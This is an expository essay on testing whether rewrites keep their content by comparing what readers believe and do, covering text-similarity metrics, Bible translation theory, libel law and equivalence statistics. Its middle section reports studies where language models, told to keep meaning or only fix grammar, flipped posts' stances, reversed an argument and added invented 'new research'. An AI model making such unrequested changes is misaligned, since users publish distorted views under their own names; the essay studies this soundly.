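# Judging whether a rewritten text keeps its content by what readers believe and do

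## What a rewriting system is asked to keep, and why one might ask readers

Text rewriting means changing a text's style while keeping its content. People now use language models for much of this work, such as making an email more formal, putting a leaflet into plain words or polishing a post before it goes online. Anyone who relies on the result needs a way to tell whether the content was kept. Most existing checks compare the two texts. Another proposal is to judge that a rewrite has kept the content if its readers end up believing or doing what readers of the original do.

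Suppose an engineer leaves this note for a colleague:

> The new pump may be leaking. Check it before Friday's run.

Here are two rewrites, a chatty one and a blunt one:

> Have a look at the new pump ahead of Friday's run, as there is some chance of a leak.

> The new pump is leaking. Check it before Friday's run.

A rewrite should change a text's style but keep its content. Content is roughly what a reader can learn from the text about how things are and what to do. Style is everything else, including word choice, tone, formality, length and order. By this definition, the chatty rewrite is faithful, but the blunt one is not, because it drops a hedge and presents a suspicion as a fact.

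Content and style are harder to separate than the example suggests. Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transfer for Texts*, called them "deeply fused" and noted that most research on changing the style of texts treated sentiment as part of style. A system in that literature could get a perfect score for turning an angry restaurant review into a happy one, though most people would say this changes the review's content.

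### Comparing the texts

Text-side tests check content by comparing the rewrite with the original. The crudest counts the words, or short runs of words, that the two share. The blunt rewrite scores very high because nine of its ten words come from the original, while only five of the chatty rewrite's nineteen words do. Tikhonov and colleagues described the same problem in BLEU, an overlap score that style researchers borrowed from machine translation. A system that copies its input gets the maximum score, and a thorough rephrasing can score low.

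Embedding similarity was supposed to do better with synonyms. An encoder, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, turns each text into a list of numbers (its embedding), and the test takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way. Texts about the same subject tend to land close together, and that turns out to be the weakness. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, took the sentence "Global warming is real" and a widely used encoder. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81 against it. "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78. After retraining on examples of negation and hedging, the encoder put the hoax sentence at 0.39 and the other at 0.85, so the fault is not beyond repair. But the retraining treated a hedged sentence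 as a near-match for the unhedged one, because the aim was to separate both from outright denial. An encoder repaired in this way has learned to put "may be leaking" close to "is leaking", and the blunt rewrite would probably still get through.

Word counts and embeddings tend to err in the same direction, and *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) gives a plausible reason. Changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase changes most of the words, so a score that mainly measures changes in wording will often rate the reversal as closer to the original. However, Frias's test sets are very small, and some of the encoders he tried did separate reversals from paraphrases once he held word overlap equal.

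The most principled of the text-side tests is mutual entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Propaganda AI* (2025) states the test as a definition of equivalence:

$$A \equiv B \iff (A \Rightarrow B) \land (B \Rightarrow A).$$

In practice a language model judges each direction. This test can in principle catch the dropped hedge, because "the pump is leaking" implies "the pump may be leaking" but not the reverse. But it goes wrong when the two texts differ a lot in length. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France ..." Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. (On pairs where someone had altered the key fact, an ordinary sentence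 encoder averaged 0.91.) Hoche and colleagues compared answers to quiz-like questions, not rewrites, but the same problem applies to rewrites because people very often ask for a text to be made shorter or longer.

### Telling the model to keep the meaning

A simpler safeguard would be to put the requirement into the instruction. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this does not secure it.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, began with a user study in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 45 were barred from using a language model, and the other 55 could use gpt-4o-mini as they liked. About half of the 55 let the model write little or none of their essay. Among the rest, the heavy users, the share of essays that gpt-4o labeled as taking no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without a model. (The paper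 reports two p-values for this, 0.017 and below 0.036, and both pass the usual threshold.) Heavy users also rated their essays as much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

Only access to the model was random, though. Participants chose how heavily to use it, and those with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more likely to let it write the essay.

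Their second experiment avoids that problem and is closer to rewriting. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students each drafted an essay on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised the draft. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models (gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku), so each machine revision can be compared with a human one. The instructions ranged from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar alone. Under the general instruction, the models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. The students' revisions clustered between 0.2 and 0.3 on a measure of how far two distributions of word counts differ, where 0 means no difference. Claude-haiku had the lowest average of the three models, at 0.476, and many of gpt-5-mini's essays went above 0.7. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models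 cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

One of the grammar edits changed a student's argument about self-driving cars. The student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude-haiku, told to correct the grammar, wrote instead that the "drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready. It dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so the premise now counts against the conclusion it was meant to support.

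It is harder to say how often this happens under such narrow instructions. The evidence of changed meaning in these cases consists of examples like this one and plots of embeddings. In the plots, the students' revisions move a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions move a long way in one. Embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning, so some of that movement may reflect changes in style.

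In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to edit short human-written posts on contested topics. Each request was to improve the post, polish it or make it more engaging, under a standing instruction to edit while "keeping the user's voice and meaning". The researchers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) with a set of classifiers built on embeddings, and defined the bias of an edit as the score after it minus the score before. A parallel task, drafting posts from one-sentence arguments, gave similar results.

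Their main analysis covers only rewrites that stayed on the author's side of the question, because, they argue, nobody would knowingly publish the others. Even among these, gemma-3-12b-it shifted posts by a statistically significant amount on every topic, towards "in favour" on all except atheism, where it shifted them the other way. The excluded rewrites are more striking, and the table shows the percentage of posts that changed sides for gemma-3-12b-it and for gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model of the nine.

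| Topic | gemma-3-12b-it: against → in favour | gemma-3-12b-it: in favour → against | gpt-5.6-luna: against → in favour | gpt-5.6-luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.78 | 0.42 | 18.80 | 0.92 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.67 | 6.41 | 14.87 | 0.64 |
| Abortion | 16.64 | 1.69 | 5.64 | 0.89 |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.69 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 0.54 |
| Donald Trump | 7.73 | 7.92 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
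| Atheism | 1.29 | 19.26 | 3.58 | 1.54 |

The classifiers are right about 87% of the time on human-written posts of this kind, and about 82% on feminism. A cheerful tone might also make them more likely to label a post "in favour" even if its argument hasn't changed. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but many of the flips are real. For example, one author had mocked a warning about melting ice and added the tag "#climatechangehoax". The rewrite by the model Ministral lost the sarcasm, added made-up "new research" and ended with "#ClimateAction".

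More forceful instructions may not help much. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to change some properties of a text, such as its formality or length, and measured how the others changed. Adding a line like "don't change anything else" made little difference. They measured style, not content, and the models they tested are now fairly old.

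Abdulhai et al. and Tsirtsis et al. used software to judge the text by counting words, comparing embeddings or labeling a stance. Abdulhai et al. also surveyed the writers about their own essays. Neither team gave the original to one group of readers and the rewrite to another to find out what each group came to believe.

### Comparing the readers

A reader-response test randomly splits comparable people into two groups, so that half read the original and half read the rewrite. In the belief version, everyone answers the same questions about the subject, and the rewrite passes if the two groups' answers are close enough. In the action version, everyone faces the same choice, and the rewrite passes if the two groups choose alike. The result depends heavily on which questions or choice the test uses and on how closely the groups must match. Translation theorists were already asking for an "equivalent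 response" from readers decades ago.

For the engineer's note, one could ask readers how likely it is that the pump leaks. Suppose readers of the original say 40% on average, readers of the chatty rewrite 45%, and readers of the blunt one 95% (invented figures). The blunt rewrite then fails the belief version. It also fails the action version if its readers order a replacement pump while the others wait. But if readers can only choose whether to check the pump before Friday, all three groups will presumably check it, and the blunt rewrite passes the action version. That might be enough for someone who only needed the pump checked.

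Such a test is appealing partly because it needs no theory of meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines paraphrases as units of language that carry the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. That is a reasonable definition, but it depends on what "the same meaning" is, which philosophers have never agreed on. A test with readers doesn't require anyone to decide whether "may be" belongs to the note's content or its tone. It only checks whether the rewrite changes readers' estimate of the risk. Choosing the questions still takes some judgement, but it is much easier to agree on "how likely is a leak?" than on what meaning is.

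Readers also react to what a text leaves out and what it hints at, which a common check on rewrites, whether the original supports each sentence, can miss. Suppose someone asks how Alex's performance went, and the full answer is "Alex sang a song, and the audience asked for another." A rewriter shortens this to "Alex sang a song," which the original fully supports. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) uses this shorter reply as a test item, and the expected answer from a reader who considers why the speaker said so little is that the performance was dull. Also checking whether the rewrite supports everything in the original would flag the missing half-sentence, but it would flag every harmless cut in the same way.

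A rewrite can add a hint and still pass even the two-way entailment check. Suppose "The treasurer resigned on Monday. The annual audit began on Tuesday." becomes "The treasurer resigned on Monday, one day before the annual audit began." Each version entails the other, but readers of the second are surely more likely to suspect the treasurer of something. Linguists call this pragmatic inference. *Let's CONFER* (2025) says it goes beyond logical entailment because it draws on context and the speaker's apparent intentions. Asking readers of each version why the treasurer left would reveal the difference.

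A hospital that has its discharge leaflet rewritten in plain English wants patients to know which symptoms are dangerous and to come back if they have them. Word overlap and embedding similarity between the two leaflets matter to the hospital only as evidence that patients will do so, and the failures above show that this evidence can be poor.

In a 1949 essay published with Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, the American mathematician Warren Weaver separated three problems: how accurately the symbols get across, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how effectively the received meaning affects conduct in the desired way. Counting shared words belongs with the first problem. The belief version of the reader-response test attempts the second. The action version resembles the third, except that it compares the receiver's conduct with the conduct the original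 text would have produced, whether or not anyone wanted it.

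## Translation and libel law as tests that already use the reader

Bible translators and libel courts judged new wordings by their effect on readers long before language models could rewrite text. Translators had to put verses into languages whose speakers had never seen snow or a synagogue. Courts had to decide when a journalist's changes to a speaker's words also changed what readers would believe about the speaker.

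### Dynamic equivalence

Eugene Nida (1914–2011) was an American who organised Bible translation from the 1940s onwards and trained translators for work in the field. Nida (1964), in *Principles of Correspondence*, distinguished two aims. Formal equivalence means staying close to the source in form and content, sentence for sentence and concept for concept, with footnotes for whatever readers would otherwise miss. Dynamic equivalence means that "the relationship between receptor and message should be substantially the same" as it was for the people who first received the message. ("Receptor" is Nida's word for a reader or listener.)

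Speakers of Shilluk, in Sudan, talk about repentance with an idiom that literally means "spit on the ground in front of someone". It comes from the end of a trial, when the two parties spit before each other to show that all is forgiven. Shilluk readers would understand "change one's mind about sin", but Nida preferred the idiom because it would mean more to them. For people who don't know snow, he suggested that "white as snow" could become "white as egret feathers". A test that checks the text for a mention of snow would reject this translation, but its readers correctly understand how white the thing is.

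Nida's dynamic equivalence tests a translation by readers' responses, but it also requires the text to be "the closest natural equivalent to the source-language message". A new text that happened to move readers in the same way would therefore not count as a translation. A similar response was only one of Nida's four requirements, along with making sense, conveying the spirit of the original and reading naturally.

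### How translators tested it

In a 1969 handbook, Nida and Charles Taber turned the idea into a standard of accuracy. They wanted the average reader to have an "overwhelming likelihood" of understanding the text correctly, according to *I Speak In Parables* (Vitrano-Wilson, 2023). Comprehension testing then became the main way to measure this kind of accuracy.

One such test is gap-filling, or "cloze", which Taylor (1953) described as a way to compare how readable two passages are. The tester deletes an equal number of words from each, for example every fifth word, and readers try to restore them. The passage with more correct restorations is the more readable. Rintala (1974) discussed the method in *An Interesting Instance of the Use of the Cloze Technique*, published in the Bible translators' journal *The Bible Translator*.

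In a gap-filling test, the tester has to choose how many words to delete and whether to accept synonyms. Somers (2000) describes an experiment in which Crook and Bishop removed every eighth word from machine translations and scored the answers first by exact word and then with synonyms allowed. Both scores correlated with the quality of the translation, though Somers could not tell how anyone had measured that quality independently. Gap-filling mostly measures how predictable a text is. A fluent verse that reverses the original's meaning could score as well as a faithful one, because the readers never see the original.

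Asking listeners to retell a passage gets closer to what readers believe. BT Training Hub's *A Clear Translation*, a guide for translation teams, suggests reading a few verses aloud and asking a listener to retell them. If the listener can do so easily, the writing is clear. Very similar guidance on Door43, a site for Bible translators, tells checkers not to compare the new text with the source at this stage. A listener can clearly retell the wrong message, so someone has to compare the translation with the original later. That person relies on their own understanding of the original, and nobody compares what the listener understood with what a first-century listener would have understood.

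Comprehension tests also don't match Nida's definition. Vitrano-Wilson argues that even the first audience of the Scriptures often didn't understand them quickly, that the difficulty was sometimes deliberate, and that the originals would therefore fail a comprehension test. His reasons are religious, but the point applies equally to riddles and to contracts that the parties left vague on purpose. Nida's definition implies that a translation should leave its readers about as puzzled as the first readers were, but a translator does better on a comprehension test by clearing up the puzzle. John Beekman and John Callow came closer to the definition in 1974 when they asked whether a translation communicates the meaning as clearly and idiomatically "as the original did" (quoted in Makutoane, Naudé and Miller-Naudé, *Quality in oral Bible translation and performance*, 2026).

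Vitrano-Wilson also complains that testers think of some questions and miss others, and that translators then improve the text for the questions on the list.

### One verse

In Romans 16:16, Paul tells the Christians of Rome to "greet one another with a holy kiss". A formal translation would keep the phrase and probably add a footnote explaining it as a customary greeting. J. B. Phillips, in his modern English New Testament, wrote "give one another a hearty handshake all around", and Nida cited this as an example of seeking equivalent effect.

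Whether Phillips's version passes depends on how the action to match is described. Suppose the congregation in Rome kissed and Phillips's readers shake hands. The two groups acted alike if the action is "greet each other warmly in the usual way", but not if it is "kiss".

The belief version gives equally mixed results. Phillips's readers would correctly say how Paul wanted people to treat each other, but they would wrongly say that Christians in Rome greeted each other with a handshake. They might also miss the greeting's religious character, because Phillips dropped "holy". Readers of the literal version would do better on the form of the greeting and its religious character, but some might wonder whether Paul was asking for something intimate.

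Nida answered the question about Roman customs by defining dynamic equivalence so that it does not require readers to understand the culture the text came from. That is a reasonable choice for a preacher who wants people to be friendly to each other, but a poor one for a historian who wants to learn about that culture.

The same substitution looks worse in a story. *Introducing Translation Studies* (Munday, 2016) mentions an Arabic version of Harry Potter in which "she kissed him on the cheek" becomes a wave and "Good-bye, Harry". The kiss is an event in the plot, so a reader of the translation who says it didn't happen has a false belief about the book.

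### What the critics said

The test requires knowing how readers respond to the original. The most famous objection is that we can't know how the first audience responded, and it is older than Nida's theory. The poet and critic Matthew Arnold raised it in lectures on Homer from the 1860s, which are printed with an opponent's reply in Arnold and Newman's *On Translating Homer*. He told translators not to try to make the English affect its readers as the *Iliad* had affected its first hearers, since "we cannot possibly tell" how it affected them. Nida nevertheless listed Arnold among those who had stated the principle. Bible Research, a website that criticises dynamic equivalence, points out that Nida took the supposed quotation from a secondary source and that Arnold had rejected the idea. Nida himself admitted that translators don't always know how the first audience responded, or how it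 was supposed to.

Arnold's alternative was to ask scholars who know Greek and have a feeling for poetry whether the translation affects them as the original does. This is still a reader-response test, but one that people can carry out. But someone who knows the original can supply whatever the translation leaves out. The engineer who wrote "may be leaking" might read "is leaking" in a rewrite and still think of the suspicion he started with. Someone testing a rewrite today has little need for Arnold's alternative, because fresh readers can still be given the original.

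A harder objection is that a text has many effects, and a new version often cannot keep them all. Nida's own example was the Greek word *tapeinos*, which English Bibles usually render as "humble". For most Greeks it meant something like "degraded" or "base", and the early Christians, many of them from the lower classes, adopted it as the name of a virtue, so "humble" conveys the virtue without the insult. A translation can also add effects. The critic Qian Hu, whom Munday cites, noted that the closest Chinese words for "animal", "vegetable", "mineral" and "monster" all contain the character *wù*, so a faithful translation of the list has a repetition that the English lacks.

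Nida accepted that "something must give" and said that meaning should generally come before style. But this rule relies on the distinction between content and style, which asking readers was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another problem is who chooses the effect to keep. In Munday's account, Edwin Gentzler saw dynamic equivalence as a device for converting people to Protestant Christianity, whatever their own culture. The translation theorist Lawrence Venuti used the example of the handshake, which replaces a kiss, to attack Nida. Translationista's *Farewell, Dynamic Equivalencer* (2011), which describes Venuti's lecture, replied that a bad example does not refute a principle. That is logically fair, but even a careful translator would naturally arrive at the handshake after deciding that warmth matters and the kiss does not, and the principle does not require a different decision.

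### Purpose, and questions left open

In 1984, the German scholars Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer argued that a translation should be judged by the purpose it serves. This became known as skopos theory, from the Greek word for "purpose". On this view, a historian's edition should keep the kiss, but a version that a congregation will act on may replace it.

Makutoane and colleagues judge the accuracy of oral Bible translations by the translation brief, the instructions about what the translation is for, and not by the source text. They apply this scheme to a liturgy about forgiveness in Sesotho, a South African language. The liturgy draws on a selection of biblical passages, so it would be odd to judge it only by whether it does what each passage originally did.

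Purpose does help to choose between effects, and Nida had already named it as one of the things that shape a translation. But the usual brief for a rewrite is "change the style and keep the content", and it is circular to say that what this means depends on the brief. Someone has to specify what readers should still be able to learn or do.

A more restrictive rule is exegetical neutrality, which Long and White set out in 1980 while arguing over how to translate a term used by the philosopher Gottlob Frege. If a passage raises a legitimate question of interpretation for native readers, the translator should, where possible, leave readers of the translation with the same question. For example, "the love of God" can mean God's love for people or their love for God. If the Greek is equally ambiguous, a translator who writes "God's love for us" has answered a question the author left open, even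 if that reading is probably right.

This conflicts with much of Nida's advice. He wrote that when a translation is meant to make people act, the translator insists on wording that nobody could misunderstand. But the literal version is not always the more neutral one. Keeping the words "holy kiss" raises a question for many English readers that the phrase presumably did not raise in Rome.

The rule also suggests that a better comprehension test would record how many readers arrive at each interpretation. If 60% of readers understand the original one way and 40% another (these figures are also invented), a rewrite that leads 95% to one of those interpretations has changed something, even if an expert would call that interpretation correct.

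### Masson and the altered quotations

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc., et al* (1991) arose from a magazine article about the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson. He had been projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives until its board dismissed him, soon after a 1981 lecture in which he presented his own theories about Freud. The journalist Janet Malcolm recorded more than 40 hours of interviews with him. Her article appeared in *The New Yorker* in 1983 and then as a book, and much of its unflattering portrait of him consisted of long passages in quotation marks.

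Masson sued for libel. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, it concerned six passages that did not appear on the tapes as Malcolm had printed them. Malcolm said she had not recorded some conversations but had typed up notes of them. Masson denied making the statements. The lower courts had ruled for Malcolm without a trial, so the justices had to resolve such disputes in Masson's favour, except where the tapes showed he was wrong, and decide whether a jury could find for him.

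As a public figure, Masson had to prove that Malcolm published something false, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. He proposed what amounts to a text-side test, under which any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar and syntax would make a quotation false. The Court rejected this test because reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and even those with a tape must punctuate and tidy up rambling speech. The justices also saw no way to separate tidying from other changes "except by reference to the meaning a statement conveys to a reasonable reader".

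The court held that deliberately altering a quotation is a knowing falsehood only if it produces "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". This rests on the older doctrine of substantial truth, which excuses small inaccuracies as long as the gist is right. The opinion quotes Robert Sack's 1980 book on libel, which says a statement is not false unless it "would have a different effect on the mind of the reader" from the effect the truth would have had. Applied to a quotation, this is very close to the belief version of the reader-response test, with the speaker's actual words as the original and the printed quotation as the rewrite. The main difference is that the court imagines how readers would respond rather than testing real ones.

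The Supreme Court also took into account what readers infer from the manner of a statement, or from the fact that someone made it. It gave the example of John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had invented the remark, it could have damaged Lennon's reputation whether or not the Beatles really were more popular. Tone is therefore part of the content if readers use it to judge the speaker. This presumably also applies when a person publishes a post under their own name after a language model has polished it.

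The appeals court had been more lenient and would have protected an altered quotation if it was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. The Supreme Court had used that phrase before, for writers who describe something ambiguous in their own words, such as a reviewer describing how a pair of loudspeakers sounds. It refused to extend the protection to these quotations, because quotation marks indicate that readers are getting the speaker's statement and not the author's view of it. Readers who don't know they are reading an interpretation cannot allow for the chance that it is wrong, and a similar problem arises when a translator resolves an ambiguity without telling them.

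### How the six passages fared

The Supreme Court compared each printed passage with the nearest material on the tapes.

| In print | On the tapes | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior analysts saw Masson as "an intellectual gigolo" | They thought him "much too junior" to appear with in public | Yes |
| He would have made Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun" | He called Freud's library "priceless" and, elsewhere, talked of parties and passing women on to a friend | Yes, though this was "a closer question" |
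| He took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it", and it was a return to his roots | No |
| Of a remark that psychoanalysis is sterile: "I don't know why I put it in" | He put it in because he believed it was true | Yes |
| Analysts would call him the greatest analyst "who ever lived" after Freud | He held a position that no other analyst held | Yes |
| Someone who asked him to do "the honorable thing" had "the wrong man" | The request also offered personal advantages | Yes |

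A "yes" does not mean that Malcolm had libelled Masson. It means that a jury had to be allowed to consider the passage.

The "wrong man" passage is the most instructive for rewriting, because the change was mainly a cut. Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, had urged Masson to keep quiet about his dismissal. In print, Eissler tells him that silence is "the honorable thing to do", and Masson comments, "Well, he had the wrong man." On the tape, Eissler also says that Masson would save face and might get his job back after a few years. Nearly every printed word is on the tape, so the passage would pass a word-overlap test. But readers of the printed version learn that Masson thought himself the wrong man for honourable conduct, while someone who heard the tape would learn that he had turned down a deal. The difference bears directly on his reputation, and the Court called it material.

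The Supreme Court ruled the other way on the passage about his name, though Malcolm cut much more. On the tape, Masson explains that his grandfather gave up the name Moussaieff in France to hide that he was Jewish. Masson first took it back as his surname, then moved it to the middle after his wife objected. Asked why he wanted the name, readers of the article would say that he liked the sound, while listeners to the tape would probably mention his family history. The passage would therefore fail the belief version on that question. The Court thought it was enough to convey that Masson took the abandoned family name as his middle name, though a biographer of Masson might well disagree.

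Justice Byron White, joined by Antonin Scalia, thought the majority had made things too complicated. On the facts the Court had to assume, Malcolm wrote that Masson had said certain words when she knew he hadn't. To White, that was already a knowing falsehood. Whether it did any harm was a separate question, which a jury should decide if reasonable jurors could disagree. He complained that under the majority's rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". His approach separates whether the words are authentic from whether the change matters to readers, two questions that a single reader-response verdict combines.

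### What the court settles in advance

Nida's translator has to decide which readers count and which of their responses to preserve, and may then judge the result. A libel court knows which readers and responses count, and who will judge, before anyone compares the texts.

The reasonable reader is a legal standard rather than a sample of people. The Supreme Court considered what such a reader would make of a nonfiction article in a magazine with a reputation for accuracy, with no hint that the quotations were reconstructions. The same words in a docudrama might have meant something different. Because this reader is a standard, it cannot die out as Homer's audience did, and Malcolm could not have picked an unusually forgiving one. But nobody can measure this reader's response, and White worried that judges would consult their own instead.

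The relevant effect in libel law is harm to reputation, which is why the court could ignore so much of what Malcolm left out about Masson's name. Its verdict is therefore a poor guide to whether a rewrite keeps content unrelated to reputation, such as the correct dose in a medical leaflet.

Whoever alters a text does not decide whether the alteration matters. Malcolm had publicly said that everything she quoted was "almost word for word", apart from changes for syntax, and a court can compare that assurance with the tapes. Likewise, if a rewriting system reports that it has kept the meaning, someone else has to check the original, and preferably also how readers understand both versions. The court never put a number on "material", so its ruling does not set how much difference to accept.

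## The same beliefs, defined and measured

A court can leave "material" without a numerical threshold because a jury decides each case. Someone who has to check thousands of rewrites needs a rule that gives the same result no matter who applies it. The belief version can be such a rule, but only after someone has chosen the readers, the questions and the tolerance.

### The definition

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so a reader who thinks a leak is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5. Let $c_r(q \mid T)$ stand for the credence that reader $r$ would have in a "yes" to question $q$ after reading text $T$. For a population of readers $P$, a question set $Q$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, a rewrite $R$ keeps the content of an original $O$ if

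$$D(O,R) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P}\left[\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big|\,c_r(q \mid O) - c_r(q \mid R)\,\big|\right] \le \varepsilon .$$

$D$ is the average gap, over all questions and all readers, between the credence a reader would have after reading the original and the credence she would have after reading the rewrite.

The invented figures for the engineer's note are 40% for the original, 45% for the chatty rewrite and 95% for the blunt one. If the leak is the only question and every reader shifts by the same amount, $D$ is 0.05 for the chatty rewrite and 0.55 for the blunt one. With any tolerance between those two values, the chatty rewrite passes and the blunt one fails, as most people would want.

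The population of readers matters because a mechanic may take "may be leaking" as routine caution, while a trainee takes it as an alarm. The sender usually knows best who will read the text. But averaging over the population can hide a large change in a few readers. A tolerance of 0.02 allows one reader in fifty to go from complete disbelief to complete certainty, as long as no other reader's belief changes.

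Someone who knows what the text is for has to choose the questions, and the number of questions also matters. Suppose one of twenty questions about a longer handover report is about the leak, and the answers to the other nineteen don't change. The blunt wording then gives a $D$ of 0.55/20, or about 0.03, which would pass at a tolerance of 0.05. Anyone could therefore help a rewrite pass by adding easy questions. It is safer to apply the tolerance to each important question separately.

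The tolerance should depend on how much harm a wrong belief would do. Even then, the same gap in credence can matter much more at some probabilities than at others. If a leaflet's rewrite raises patients' estimate of a rare side effect from 0.1% to 2.1%, the gap is only 0.02, but the patients now think the risk is 21 times as large. For rare events, a tolerance on the ratio of the two estimates makes more sense.

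Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, use a stricter definition of the same type, in which two texts are equivalent if every observation in a chosen set gives the same result for both. They compressed short stories and had a language model judge whether each reconstruction was good enough. The first standard required the right characters, and later standards added the conflict, the events and the ending. With each added requirement, fewer reconstructions passed and the system needed longer codes. They conclude that a compression result means little unless readers know which standard was used. The same is true of a company's claim that 98% of its rewrites preserve meaning.

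### Small shifts add up

If a second version of a text matches the first exactly on every question, and a third matches the second, then the third also matches the first. This isn't guaranteed when versions only have to match within a tolerance, because small differences can add up to more than the tolerance.

Suppose ten people edit the handover report in turn, and each checks that readers' credence in a leak has moved by no more than 0.02 from the version he received. All ten edits can pass while the credence climbs from 0.40 to 0.60. In general, the distance between the first and last versions can be as large as the sum of the steps:

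$$D(T_0,T_{10}) \le D(T_0,T_1) + D(T_1,T_2) + \dots + D(T_9,T_{10}) \le 10 \times 0.02 = 0.2 .$$

This worst case happens only if all the edits move the credence in the same direction. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower it, ten edits would typically move it by about 0.06. But models do tend to favour one direction. In the experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues, gemma-3-12b-it shifted posts towards "in favour" on five of the six topics, so a post that went through the same model several times could shift substantially.

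Comparing every version with the original solves this problem. The second edit would then fail, because it leaves readers' beliefs 0.04 away from where the original left them. This only works if someone kept the original, and people who paste drafts from one program into another often don't.

### Shifts that cancel out

The definition compares two credences of the same reader, and nobody can observe both, because someone who has read the original already knows about the pump when she opens the rewrite. A reader-response test therefore needs two groups. It measures the difference between the groups, which can be much smaller than $D$.

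For example, a union representative writes to "fellow workers" about a new shift plan, and a rewrite presents the same facts to "team members" in the style of the personnel department. The test measures readers' credence that the plan will be good for staff. Half of the readers trust the union and half trust the management. Suppose the union's supporters have a credence of 0.7 after the original and 0.3 after the rewrite, while the management's supporters go from 0.3 to 0.7. Every reader's credence has changed by 0.4. But among the readers of either text, half answer 0.3 and half answer 0.7, so the average and every other statistic of the answers are the same for both texts, and a larger sample would not reveal the change.

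Medical trials and product tests have the same problem. *What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that a change with zero average effect can still harm a sizeable part of the population. The paper works out how much researchers can learn about the size of that part from the data and what they knew about people beforehand.

Suppose readers answer a yes-or-no question, and half say yes after each version. The share of all readers who would have switched from yes to no could be anywhere from zero to half. Now suppose readers first report whom they trust, and half of them support the union. If 90% of these supporters say yes after the original but only 10% do after the rewrite, at least 80% of them would have switched from yes to no, which is at least 40% of all readers.

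So it helps to ask people's opinions before they read anything, then compare the versions separately within each opinion group. However, this only reveals splits that the testers asked about. If the letter moved older and younger readers in opposite directions, but the test grouped them by trust in the union, the shifts could cancel within each group as they did before. Each group also needs enough readers to compare the versions.

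### How many readers it takes

Finding no statistically significant difference between readers' answers to two versions does not show that the rewrite keeps the content. Suppose a company gives each version to 50 readers and asks for the chance of a leak on a scale from 0 to 100. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an ordinary test at the 5% level would miss a true shift of 8 points about two times out of three. The fewer readers the company tests, the more likely it is to miss such a shift and pass the rewrite.

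An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the rewrite has shifted readers too far, and the rewrite passes only if the data rule this out. The usual method is two one-sided tests. With a tolerance of 5 points, one checks whether the data rule out a fall of 5 points or more, and the other checks for a rise of the same size. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out a shift exactly at its limit. The rewrite must pass both, which is equivalent to the 90% confidence interval for the difference lying entirely between −5 and +5. With 50 readers per version, the interval extends about 8 points either side of the observed difference, so the rewrite can't pass even if the two averages are identical.

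To find how many readers are enough, suppose the rewrite truly makes no difference and the company wants an 80% chance of passing it. With standard deviation $\sigma$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$ in points, the number of readers per version is about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level. The 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of failing, split evenly between a result that looks too low and one that looks too high. For $\sigma = 25$, $n$ is about 430 with a tolerance of 5 points and about 2,700 with a tolerance of 2 points.

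Those numbers assume that the rewrite doesn't shift readers at all. If it shifts them by 2 points, well within a tolerance of 5, the company needs about 860 readers per version for the rewrite to have the same chance of passing. Ten editors can't prevent drift by using a stricter tolerance. To keep the total shift within 2 points, each would have to work to a tolerance of 0.2, and by the same formula each check would take nearly 270,000 readers per version.

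Passing still doesn't prove that $D$ is small. The difference between two group averages is at most $D$ for that question, so a large difference shows that the rewrite fails. But the difference can also be small because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

Experiments of roughly this size exist. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports on 4,563 people who read either original texts or a model's simplified versions, then answered multiple-choice questions. The 31 texts covered subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Readers of the simplified versions got 3.9 percentage points more of the answers right, whether or not they could look back at the text.

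Taken literally, the belief version of the definition counts this 3.9-point improvement against the rewrite, because its readers no longer share the misunderstandings of people who struggled with the original. With a tolerance of 2 points, the rewrite would fail for being clearer. One solution is to take the baseline response only from people who can read the original without difficulty. Their answers show what the original conveys when its style is not in the way.

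### Asking native speakers about simplified news

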